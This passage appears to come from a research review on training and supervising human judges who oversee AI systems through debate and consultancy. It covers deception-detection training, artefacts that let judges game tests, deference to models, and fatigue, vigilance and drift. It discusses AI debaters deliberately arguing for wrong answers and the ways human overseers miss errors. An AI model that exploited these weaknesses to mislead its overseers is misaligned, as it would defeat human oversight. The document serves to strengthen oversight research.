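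By contrast, *Teaching professionals to detect deception* (2012) tested a two-and-a-half-hour workshop on detecting deception from the content of statements. The accuracy of 99 staff at a secure forensic hospital rose from 61% to 70% on written transcripts, which are closer to what a debate judge reads. The study compared the same people before and after, so it can't separate the effect of the workshop from the effect of taking the test twice.

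Judges of AI systems shouldn't learn the particular signs taught in these courses. Truthful people tend to give more detail, correct themselves spontaneously and admit to forgetting things because they are describing real memories, but a language model can add details and corrections to any story. The advice to judge the content may carry over, as may some practical findings about teaching. Lessons of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect, while longer ones did. Written instructions worked, alone or combined with a talk, but a talk or video alone did not, perhaps because people couldn't go back over it.

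Much less is known about how long the benefit of training lasts. Hauch and colleagues recommend testing people again after various delays and repeating the training for professionals. People who oversee AI systems for a living will need to keep the skill long after their training ends.

### Inoculation against misinformation

A newer approach is modelled on vaccination. People learn about common manipulation techniques and see weakened examples of them, in the hope that they will resist real manipulation later. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players spread misinformation to learn how it works. Teaching judges about padding and false choices before they read a debate is similar to this approach.

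Early studies of inoculation games such as *Bad News* reported that players became better at rejecting fake news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, and found that players had become more inclined to call everything false. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve players' ability to tell them apart. If this reanalysis is right, inoculation training produced the same pattern as the training in the worked example.

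In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using much more data. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious in general.

Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments in the second analysis came from the researchers' own group, so a flaw they share would affect the whole result. For instance, if the fake items had unusually obvious signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot them without getting better at judging real news. He also notes that an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones. He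 considers inoculation more plausible after the new analysis, but still open to doubt.

*Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study in India, suggests that the choice of test headlines can produce an apparent training effect. An earlier experiment in India had reported better discrimination after people played *Bad News*, but it used one set of headlines before the game and another after it. The preregistered study repeated the experiment and swapped the two sets for some participants. Overall, the game changed neither discrimination nor suspicion, though people who saw the sets in the original order showed some sign of greater suspicion. Researchers who train judges should swap their test sets in the same way.

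Even people who learn to recognise manipulation may not apply what they learned. According to *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), there is good evidence that inoculated people recognise manipulation when researchers ask them to look for it, but the benefit was limited when people were scrolling through a feed. A judge who can label fallacies in a quiz might likewise overlook them while deciding who is right. The test after training should therefore ask for ordinary verdicts without mentioning manipulation.

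The benefits also fade. Neuroscience News describes five experiments in which more than 11,000 people learned about manipulation from texts, videos or a game. The effects of the texts and videos could last about a month, while those of the game faded sooner. Reminders helped people retain what they had learned. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found that people gained more from such games when they also practised with feedback (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, 2024).

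Practice with feedback may not be enough by itself to teach judges to recognise misleading arguments, however. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, randomly assigned 282 people to groups, some of which practised telling true headlines from fake ones and learned the answers. Those who practised did no better on new headlines than people with no training. But judges have more to learn from each debate than from a headline, because a debate has quotations and a rebuttal, whereas a headline contains very little to check.

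### Recognising AI-written text

Researchers have also tried to train people to recognise text written by AI. Clark and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found that untrained people could not tell GPT-3 passages from human writing. They tried three quick forms of training: detailed instructions, annotated examples and pairs of examples. The best raised accuracy to only 55%, and the improvement was not significant across the stories, news articles and recipes tested.

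Yet some people become very good at this task without lessons. Russell and colleagues (2025) asked people who often used language models for writing to classify 300 articles as human-written or AI-generated. The majority vote of five of them was wrong on only one article. Long experience may have taught them what a short lesson couldn't. But they were also judging text from different models, and frequent users may differ from other people to begin with.

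People can learn a model's habits in great detail, which is encouraging for oversight studies. But knowing that a machine wrote an argument doesn't show whether the argument is true. In a debate between two copies of one model, both sides also have the same style. Familiarity with a model helps a judge only if the model argues differently when it is wrong.

### A training module with honest and misleading cases

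None of these trials trained people to judge debates, so designing a course for judges is partly guesswork. The evidence suggests that a course should last at least an hour, include written material, concentrate on the content of arguments and give honest experts as much attention as dishonest ones. The last point is the easiest to neglect, because a course on misleading arguments would naturally use those arguments as its examples.

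A sensible training course would use equal numbers of four kinds of case. The table describes these cases for consultancies, in which the judge can accept or reject a single expert's answer, and gives what a wrong verdict in each would suggest.

| | The expert is right | The expert is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | The judge is too suspicious in general | The judge missed a gap in the evidence |
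| Argument with padding, jargon, anchoring or a fallacy | The judge is punishing the style | The style may have misled the judge |

Most courses would leave out the bottom left cell. Honest experts sometimes ramble or use a bad argument for a true conclusion, and in the study by Liu and colleagues, manipulative debaters were right as often as they were wrong. Judges need practice at discounting the padding and judging whether the remaining evidence is good enough. They also need practice with the plain cases, because about half the people who read a plain debate thought they had noticed biased argument in it.

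The course could run as follows:

1. Judges read one page of checks and keep it beside them. Does the quotation support the claim, or only mention the same subject? What does the text around it say? What would we expect to find in the story if the other answer were true? Has the expert answered the best objection?
2. They study two versions of the same argument, one plain and one padded, and list the evidence in each. The lists should be identical. They then do the same with a fallacy, and decide whether the conclusion still stands without the faulty step.
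3. They judge eight short cases, two from each cell of the table, in random order. After each verdict, they learn the answer and see which piece of evidence should have decided the case.
4. They question two consultants about new stories, one honest and one dishonest, without knowing which is which. They practise asking for surrounding text and presenting the rival story. Afterwards, both consultants explain what they found hard to answer.

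The fourth step is only for judges who will be able to question experts. It should include the honest consultant so that judges see how an honest expert responds to pressure. If they question only liars, they may treat any hesitation as proof of a lie.

To find out whether the course works, researchers should randomly assign some judges to take it and have the others spend the same time judging ordinary practice cases. Without this comparison, they couldn't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of practice. Both groups would take one test before and a different one after, each with 20 true and 20 false cases, again divided equally between plain and manipulated arguments. Half of each group should take the two tests in the opposite order.

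Forty cases are too few to assess one person, but 30 judges in each group would give 600 verdicts on false cases per group. If judges reject about 75% of those cases, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 2.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty will be somewhat larger, because everyone judges the same cases and some judges are better than others, but a gain of ten points should still be detectable.

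Researchers should report how often each group rejected true cases and false ones, along with a measure of discrimination (d′ or the area under the ROC curve). If trained judges reject more false cases and no more true ones, the course has worked. If both rates rise and discrimination stays the same, the researchers should show judges the true cases they rejected, add more honest experts to the practice set, and test the revised course on new judges. They should also retest everyone on new cases about a month later, since a benefit that disappears by then would be of little use to an overseer who took the course only once.

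## Checking whether judges have learned the test instead of the skill

Training can raise judges' scores without making them better overseers. Final test cases usually have the same question writers, model and rules as the practice cases, so a judge can do well by learning whatever the two sets have in common. A dataset artefact is a regularity that gives away answers in a study but wouldn't exist in real oversight. Judges who learn to use one aren't necessarily cheating, and may not know they are doing it.

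### Clues outside the argument

Michael and colleagues asked judges to predict the question writer's answer, so judges had good reason to guess what the writer had in mind. In real use, the right reading of an ambiguous question depends instead on the user's situation and reasons for asking.

One of their published transcripts shows how hard it is to separate guessing from judging. The debaters disagreed about why a Russian spy in a story sold small arms to some Cubans. One said the spy wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the other said he wanted to make trouble for the Americans. In the last round, the judge went from 60% to 99% confidence in the scapegoat answer, which was correct. The judge explained that this answer felt like the twist at the end of the story, and that the other debater had not contested the evidence for it. Only the second of these reasons would help an overseer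 with material other than fiction.

Wrong answers can also have a recognisable style. Question writers for QuALITY were encouraged to invent tempting wrong answers, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of readers got right after 45 seconds with the story. After seeing enough of these questions, a judge might learn to distrust whichever answer looks right at first glance. That rule could work on questions chosen because they mislead hurried readers but fail on ordinary ones.

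Language models pick up question writers' habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that models scored higher when their input identified the crowdworker who wrote each example, and often did poorly on examples by workers missing from the training data. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found that crowdworkers also picked up patterns from the examples in their instructions and repeated them in the questions they wrote. Neither study tested people judging AI systems, so it is unclear how much judges pick up such patterns.

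Seeing the same story twice would help a judge more directly. The quotations in a human debate revealed 3.5% of the story on average, and those in a human consultancy revealed 5.8%. Experts often summarise the plot as well. A judge who got the same story again with a different question would start with that information.

Judges can also learn about the people they are judging. Michael and colleagues hid everyone's name until the session was over, and their feedback form asked participants whether they could guess who else had taken part. In a group of 19, there is a real risk that a judge will recognise a debater's writing, and the judge may also know how that person argues when defending a wrong answer.

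Response times can also hint at which debater is dishonest. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, presumably because it takes time to make a false answer fit the text. A judge who saw each speech arrive could favour the faster debater without reading either speech. Michael and colleagues therefore showed judges the latest speeches only once both debaters had finished. Consultancy has no second speech to wait for, so researchers would need to add a fixed delay or use finished transcripts.

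Finished transcripts can contain clues to the answer if they include comments from an earlier judge. When Khan and colleagues used old human debates to train an AI judge, they removed the human judge's last comment because it often showed which answer the judge was leaning towards.

### Learning one model's giveaways

Judges did better when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), which is odd because the story should contain more support for the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie, or a good argument for the other answer, was a strong sign that GPT-4 had the wrong side. When GPT-4 was honest, there was no lie to catch, so judges could never be sure it had the right side. Judges seem to have been working out which side the researchers had given GPT-4, and only indirectly which answer the story supported.

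With only 76 of these consultancies, the 13-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points and could be due to chance. The contrast with human consultants is more reliable, because judges saw through only 60% of the dishonest human consultants. Judges also seemed to differ in skill more with the GPT-4 consultant than in any other setting, possibly because some had learned its giveaways and others hadn't, but each judge had too few sessions for us to be confident of this.

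The giveaways were especially useful because judges knew that the consultant was wrong half the time. If the same judges checked 1,000 answers from a model that got only 50 wrong, and kept making mistakes at the same rates, they would reject about 44 of the wrong answers but also 247 of the 950 right ones. About 85% of their rejections would be mistakes. Their accuracy would be 75%, compared with 95% for someone who accepted everything. Overseers would probably become less suspicious once they noticed how often the model was right, but a study in which half the answers are wrong can't show how well they would adjust.

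Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, and that rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions led to concessions on another 3% of questions. If a model always conceded when it was wrong, judges would be right every time, and researchers would learn nothing about how judges handle a model that keeps arguing.

The researchers recommend giving the honest and dishonest debaters the same instructions, except for the answer each must defend. Telling a model that its answer is wrong makes it more likely to concede. Different instructions could also produce small differences in style, which judges might learn to recognise.

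### Answering what you know and trusting the model on the rest

People can also appear to oversee a model when they are mostly deferring to it. Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the model had helped the people in their trial outscore it. Recchia and colleagues tested this by comparing how many messages people sent before right and wrong answers, both in the original data and in a repeat of the experiment. Each row of the table covers about 400 answers.

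| Task and data | Average messages before a right answer | Average messages before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, original | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Exam questions, repeat | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Reading comprehension, original | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reading comprehension, repeat | 4.4 | 4.6 |

People who questioned the model for longer were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. This fits Recchia and colleagues' suspicion that people took a shortcut by answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

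The evidence is only correlational. People probably ask more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so longer conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped. Conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy on reading comprehension, so the shortcut may not explain people's success on that task.

Still, a rough calculation shows that the shortcut could account for the whole result on the exam questions. Let *k* be the share of questions a person knows and *m* the model's accuracy on the others:

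accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *m*

People working alone got 57% right. If they guessed among four options whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 43% of the answers. To reach the 75% that people achieved with the model, they would need it to be right on 56% of the remaining questions:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.56 = 0.75

The model got 66% right overall, so it would also have to be right on about 79% of the questions that people knew. That is plausible, since questions that are easy for people are often easy for models too.

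With a model that is right 95% of the time on every kind of question, the same people would score 97%. But if they were wrong about a tenth of the things they thought they knew, they would score 93%, less than the 95% they would get by accepting every answer. In both cases, they would catch none of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves, where oversight is most needed.

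Bowman and colleagues excluded the participant who did best without help, but the others still knew many of the answers, which is enough for the shortcut to work.

Recchia and colleagues then used questions that few participants could answer, about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. On their own, the 192 participants got 55% of these two-option questions right, barely better than chance. After talking to a model that was right 75% of the time, they got 71%, but they would have done better by always accepting the model's first answer. This fits the idea that knowledge had helped people in the earlier trial, although the two experiments also used different models and participants.

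The researchers also examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model had first chosen the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer and argued for the right one. In another 12, people were right for reasons such as luck, prior knowledge or choosing an answer by mistake. In the remaining 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Only these 40 look like oversight, and catching contradictions may not work on a more consistent model. Researchers usually study wrong verdicts, but reading a sample of the right ones is a good way to find shortcuts.

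### Safeguards already in use

Besides limiting judges to one question per story, Khan and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, so that judges couldn't gain by always choosing the first or second. People did tend to favour one position, and more strongly when they had no arguments to read. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues made A the correct answer exactly half the time, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Otherwise judges might have learned, for example, that the model was less reliable when it chose B. They also rewrote the law and surgery questions and checked that a web search did not find the originals.

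The most informative safeguard is the no-transcript baseline, in which people choose an answer after seeing only the question and the options. In the study by Khan and colleagues, people in this baseline were right 60% of the time, compared with 88% for debate judges, so most of the judges' accuracy probably came from the debates. The comparison is approximate because the baseline used a different set of 24 questions. If people tended to make the same guess on each question, the baseline's 480 verdicts provide little more information than 24 independent verdicts would.

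It is also unclear why people did better than chance. An AI judge with no transcript got 48%, so people seem to have noticed something it missed. They may have used common sense about which answer was more plausible. But the researchers ran the baseline after the main test, when their judges had already given more than 3,000 verdicts. If the same judges took part, as seems likely, some of the extra ten points could have come from experience with this kind of question. A baseline run before the judges practised would have helped separate the two explanations.

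Michael and colleagues had no separate baseline, but their judges nearly always started close to 50%. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a judge who says 50% might still guess right 60% of the time if forced to choose. Researchers should therefore ask judges for a choice as well as a probability.

They could also check whether these starting probabilities became more accurate over the months of the study, which would suggest that judges were learning to guess the answers. This risk was greater here than in the study by Khan and colleagues because these judges found out the correct answer after every case and could learn which guesses worked.

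Baselines can also show that a protocol adds nothing. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online. They were right about 74% of the time, but GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, and ten people who did the same research without AI help were right 73% of the time.

These precautions use up questions quickly. Five tests of 40 questions each would use all 200 that Khan and colleagues had. Researchers can make the supply last longer by giving different questions to different judges, because a story is spoiled only for those who have seen it.

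### A test for practised judges

Researchers can find out what judges have learned by changing one part of the study at a time and checking whether practised judges still do better than new ones. The two groups should be chosen at random, and the new judges should learn the interface and the rules first. Both groups then take the same tests, without learning any answers.

| Test | What it shows |
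|---|---|
| Question and options only, with no transcript | If practised judges do better, they have learned to guess from the questions |
| New questions from the usual writers, with the usual model | The total benefit of practice on familiar material |
| Questions by other writers about another kind of text, with the usual model | If the lead shrinks, part of it depended on the question set |
| The usual kind of question, with a different model | If the lead shrinks, part of it depended on the old model's habits |
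| Consultancy in which one answer in ten is wrong, instead of half | If practised judges reject too many right answers, they have learned to expect too many lies |

All but the first two rows are transfer tests, which give judges unfamiliar material to show what their skill depends on. New questions alone are not enough to show this. Each experiment in the study by Khan and colleagues used new questions, and in every experiment with GPT-4 models, judges were right in 86% to 92% of the debates they read as finished transcripts. They clearly weren't remembering answers, but all the questions came from the same collection and had passed the same filters, so a habit that worked on one set would probably have worked on the others.

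The same study also shows why new judges are needed. After the main test, Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and collected 519 more verdicts. Judges became less accurate in debates. They may have been relying on GPT-4-Turbo's habits, or the new models' weaker arguments may have made the debates harder to judge. Having new judges read the same debates could have shown whether the experienced judges had lost their advantage or everyone found the debates harder.

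The last test in the table needs more cases than the others. If each group has 30 judges who each see 20 answers, and a tenth of the answers are wrong, each group gives only 60 verdicts on wrong answers. Researchers should report these verdicts separately from those on right answers. They should not tell judges the new error rate at first, because overseers may not know how often their model is wrong. They could then reveal it and see whether judges adjust.

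This test doesn't work for debates, where one of the two answers is always right. Researchers could instead include a few debates in which both answers are wrong. QuALITY makes this easy because every question has three wrong answers. A good judge should become less confident in these debates, while a judge who has learned that one answer is always right will probably pick an answer anyway.

### When a ten-point gain shrinks to three

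Here is what the results might look like in a hypothetical study where researchers changed the question writers and the model together.

| | New judges | Practised judges | Gain from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transcript, familiar kind of question | 55% | 59% | 4 points |
| Debates with familiar questions and model | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Debates with new kinds of question and a new model | 68% | 71% | 3 points |

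The best estimate is that practice adds three points on new material, and that the other seven depended on the familiar questions or model. The new judges' scores support this interpretation, because they were almost as high on the new material (68%) as on the familiar material (70%), so the new material doesn't seem to be much harder. If they had dropped to 55%, the new debates might have been too uninformative for even a skilled judge to do well.

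Learning to guess probably explains some of the missing seven points. Practised judges were four points better without a transcript, but the researchers can't subtract four from ten, because a good guess adds nothing when the debate has already led the judge to the right answer. Guessing therefore probably contributed less than four points to the judges' scores in debates. The rest of the missing seven points may have come from knowing the model. To find out, the researchers would need to change the questions and the model separately.

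Someone who will supervise the same model for a year can use what they know about it, at least until the developer updates it, so it would be wrong to dismiss all seven points for that job. Three points is the better guide for someone who will oversee future models.

These numbers are uncertain. If each group had 30 judges who gave 20 verdicts in each row, the three-point gain would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. The true gain could plausibly be between minus two and eight points, so the researchers couldn't conclude that any of the skill had transferred. They also couldn't be sure that the gain had shrunk, because the seven-point drop would have a standard error of about 3.6 points and a range of about zero to 14. Four times as many verdicts would narrow that range to roughly 3 to 11. All these ranges would really be somewhat wider, because the verdicts are not independent.

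Even with more data, a small gain on new material could mean that the practice encouraged shortcuts, not that judges can't learn a general skill. If every practice case comes from one model and one group of question writers, judges can't tell which of their habits will work elsewhere. The researchers could train another group of judges on several models and kinds of question, so that a habit that works with only one of them soon leads to mistakes. They would then need to test those judges on a model and a question set left out of the training.

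## Planning session length: fatigue, falling vigilance and drift

Weighing arguments is tiring, so even skilled judges may reason less carefully about every case late in a session. When mistakes are rare, judges may also miss more of them as the session goes on, even if each case is easy. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Judges' standards can also drift, so evidence that satisfied them in the first week no longer does in the eighth.

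Drift is a change in a judge's standards, so it can affect a judge who is fully alert, and unlike tiredness, it doesn't go away after a night's sleep. It can also leave accuracy unchanged. For example, a judge might keep choosing the same answers but state less confidence in them each week.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar observers searching for submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved one step round a blank dial every second, and 12 times in 20 minutes it jumped twice the usual distance. Observers watched for up to two hours and had to report these jumps, which made up about 1% of the movements.

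*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research, reports that in Mackworth's results, published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. A half-hour break restored it completely. Observers also improved sharply after a telephone message at the one-hour mark urged them to try harder, though the interruption may have helped as much as the encouragement. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

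*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of vigilance research. The main meta-analysis it describes, by See and colleagues (1995), covered 138 conditions from 42 studies. People's ability to tell signals from other events fell by an average of 0.71 standardised units between the first and last parts of a session, a fairly large effect.

Mackworth's half hour is nevertheless a poor guide to how long someone can judge debates, because a judge can reread a transcript, while an observer who looked away for a second could miss a jump and have no way to check it.

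### Three explanations for the decline

Some psychologists think monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention, which only rest can restore. Others think the supply stays the same, but bored people give more of it to other thoughts. A third possibility is that people notice as much as before but become less willing to report it, perhaps because they have learned there is rarely anything to report.

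These explanations predict somewhat different mistakes. The table shows what to expect from a reviewer who accepts each AI output unless they flag an error.

| What has changed | Subtle errors flagged | Obvious errors flagged | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has less attention left and discriminates less well | Fewer | About the same | More |
| The reviewer's mind wanders, and they accept some outputs unread | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
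| The reviewer wants stronger evidence before flagging anything | Fewer | About the same | Fewer |

The last column is hard to use because people in monitoring tasks rarely raise false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly flags one correct output in 50 at first and none later, researchers can't tell that drop from chance. They will see only that the reviewer catches fewer errors, which looks like worse discrimination.

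Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which Thomson and colleagues dealt with this problem. People watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the researchers added near misses (names of animals without four legs) so that people would make more false alarms. When they compared only the targets and the near misses, discrimination no longer declined, but people still became less willing to respond. Other psychologists dispute how widely this applies. A reanalysis of another large study found evidence of lapses, in which people fail to respond at all, rather than of worse discrimination.

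Feedback can also help separate the explanations. If performance declines because attention runs out, telling people their score might make them try harder throughout, but it shouldn't stop the decline. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) tested this with students who watched for a zero among similar letters. After each block of 90 characters, some students saw their accuracy, while the others had only an equally long pause. In the first experiment, with 595 students, discrimination fell by 0.60 standard deviations without feedback and hardly at all with it. In a longer second experiment, with 99 students, it fell by 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it.

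Feedback made no difference in a third experiment, with 281 students at another university. These students did better overall, which may have left less for feedback to improve. The first two results are evidence against the idea that attention simply runs out, but they don't disprove it. Klein and Feltmate think each explanation is partly true and that several causes often operate at once.

### When errors are rare

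Many oversight studies make half the arguments wrong. Suppose instead that 2% of an AI system's outputs are wrong and a reviewer checks 50 of them. The reviewer will see one wrong output on average, and the probability of seeing none is:

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

In 36% of such sessions, researchers would learn nothing about whether the reviewer can catch errors. They would need about 40 sessions to see how one reviewer handles 20 errors that appear early in a session and 20 that appear late.

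People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in a study by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The effect also appears when targets are less rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half the displays contained one and 40% when a tenth did.

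If reviewers of AI outputs behaved like the people Wolfe and colleagues tested, a study in which half the outputs were wrong would make them look much more reliable than they are. If 20 of 1,000 real outputs were wrong, we would expect the reviewers to miss one or two based on the study, but they would miss about six. These experiments used images, so the size of the effect could be quite different for written arguments.

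Unlike the vigilance decrement, the prevalence effect depends on how common targets are, not on how long someone has been working. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that it also occurs when the material stays in view. Shorter sessions may therefore do little to reduce it.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to recognise targets did not reliably change. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, so the average shift may be too high. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

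The shift was larger when people learned the correct answer after every trial, probably because the answer was nearly always that there had been nothing to find. Continuous feedback could therefore make reviewers miss more errors if errors are rare. Without feedback, standards may drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which one category became rarer and people began to include things in it that they had previously left out. A reviewer who sees few serious errors might similarly start flagging trivial ones, although search experiments have not reliably found this.

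Boredom may explain much of the prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people each search 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The causal link is uncertain because people were reporting on their own thoughts and the researchers did not control when minds wandered. If it is real, keeping reviewers interested may work better than telling them to be suspicious.

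### What happens in real screening work

Concern about vigilance has led to strict rules in some jobs, such as a break every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners. But Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found only four earlier studies of vigilance in real work, with mixed results (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). In one, some baggage screeners worked for 20 minutes and others for up to 60 with optional breaks, and both groups caught the same share of simulated threats.

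Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the breast scans of 1,069,566 women in England. Two of 360 experts checked each woman's scans independently, setting their own pace and breaks. The share of cancers they found did not change as they checked up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most experts over two hours.

The experts' false alarms became less common as a session went on. They called back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start, 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Their time per case also fell by about a quarter, from 74 seconds to 55. The order of the cases did not explain this, because in half the trial the two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern.

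The researchers suggest that the experts came to want stronger evidence of cancer before calling a woman back, which is a form of drift within a single day. After a short break, experts called back more women again, though not as many as first thing in the morning.

A stricter standard can do harm. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the cancer detection rate also fell by 5%.

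This evidence is reassuring about long sessions, but the experts were highly trained and could stop when they liked. A crowdworker who has to finish 40 debates to get paid may keep going when a radiologist would take a break.

### Reviewing AI output

People who supervise AI agents often have to approve one action after another. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that relying on automation also weakens the skills people need to step in when it fails. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. This is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how quickly approval fatigue sets in.

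People also check less on purpose. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Sometimes they didn't notice at the time that they were checking less. Judges in a study may make similar choices, especially if nothing bad happens when they make mistakes.

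Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and wrote comments on how the chatbot should have behaved. A researcher attended the tutors' weekly meetings, and the tutors completed four questionnaires and took part in two workshops.

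The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and one called it "like a chore". They didn't know whether their comments had any effect. Despite the practice, only one tutor's sense of mastery rose between weeks 5 and 9, and some tutors' fell.

In week 9, the researchers changed the interface so tutors could choose which conversations to review, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. They also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the chatbot's instructions so it would explain less and give away less in its hints.

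These changes had mixed results. Tutors liked choosing conversations and sharing them, and the sense of mastery rose for all but one tutor, whose rating did not change. But the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. Most also rated the work as no better, or worse, at connecting them with other people, perhaps because the new features had made them notice what was missing. The researchers introduced all the changes at once and had only about three weeks left to observe the results, so it is hard to tell which ones helped.

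The study didn't measure whether tutors missed more of the chatbot's mistakes, but it shows that a light workload doesn't prevent boredom. Letting judges choose their cases might help, as it did here, but in an experiment they might choose easier cases under one protocol than under another. Showing them how the researchers use their verdicts avoids this problem, as long as it doesn't reveal any answers.

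The tutors also contradicted themselves. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared standard for how the chatbot should behave, which no interface can supply. Without one, researchers can show that verdicts have changed but not whether they have become worse.

### Keeping judges reliable

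Researchers can use five fairly simple procedures.

| Procedure | What it detects or prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on session length | Limits tiredness but doesn't measure it | More sittings to arrange, and more chances for judges to drop out |
| Breaks | Restore attention, and a jump in accuracy afterwards suggests that it had fallen | Standards may shift for a while after each break |
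| Anchor items | Detect drift | Judges spend time on cases that don't count towards the main results |
| Planted errors | Detect failures to notice rare mistakes | Errors become more common than in real use |
| Response-time checks | Detect skimming and lapses | They also flag judges who are fast and accurate |

Nobody has established how long people can judge debates before their verdicts become less accurate. An hour per sitting is a reasonable starting point, and a pilot study can show whether accuracy falls sooner. Judges should be free to pause when they need to, but the main breaks should come at the same points under every protocol, so that no protocol has more of its cases judged just after a break.

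Anchor items are cases with agreed answers that researchers use at set times to check whether judges' standards have changed. A judge who sees the same debate twice may remember the first verdict, so it is better to give each anchor to half the panel early in the study and to the other half late. The anchors should include both sound and unsound answers, so that researchers can see whether judges have become stricter or worse at telling the two apart.

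If 30 judges each see five sound anchors early and five late, and accept about 80% of them, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a ten-point change would be just detectable. This method measures drift in the whole panel. To measure drift in one judge, researchers have to repeat cases after several weeks and hope that the judge has forgotten them.

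Planted errors are mistakes that researchers insert among real outputs. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, then tell the screener that the threat was artificial. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed 50 planted ones, with feedback, into 250 ordinary displays. Further experiments suggested that planting helped by making targets seem more common, and that it mainly helped people find targets that closely resembled the planted ones.

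Planted factual errors may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a security flaw. They also change the conditions being studied. If one of 50 outputs is already wrong, adding five more wrong outputs raises the error rate from 2% to 11%. If the eventual overseers will have planted errors in their work, the study should include them at the same rate. Otherwise, researchers should use them sparingly and pool the results across sessions, because a handful of errors is too few to judge a single session. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors will catch all five in a session about a third of the time.

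An organisation that only wants to catch more errors may do as well by adding a second reviewer as by planting cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people check each scan.

Response times are easy to record but difficult to interpret. A judge who finishes a 1,000-word debate in 30 seconds can't have read it properly. The breast-screening experts, though, got faster without missing more cancers, and the people Dewis and colleagues studied took longer to decide that a target was absent when their minds wandered. Researchers should set limits for impossibly fast or very slow verdicts before the study begins, and use less extreme times only as a reason to look more closely at a judge's work.

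### Why four short sittings are better than one long one

A single long sitting makes it impossible to separate learning from tiredness. Suppose that judges start at 70% accuracy, gain half a percentage point from each case they complete, and lose one point to tiredness for each case they have completed since their last rest:

accuracy = 70 + 0.5 × (all cases completed) − 1 × (cases completed in this sitting)

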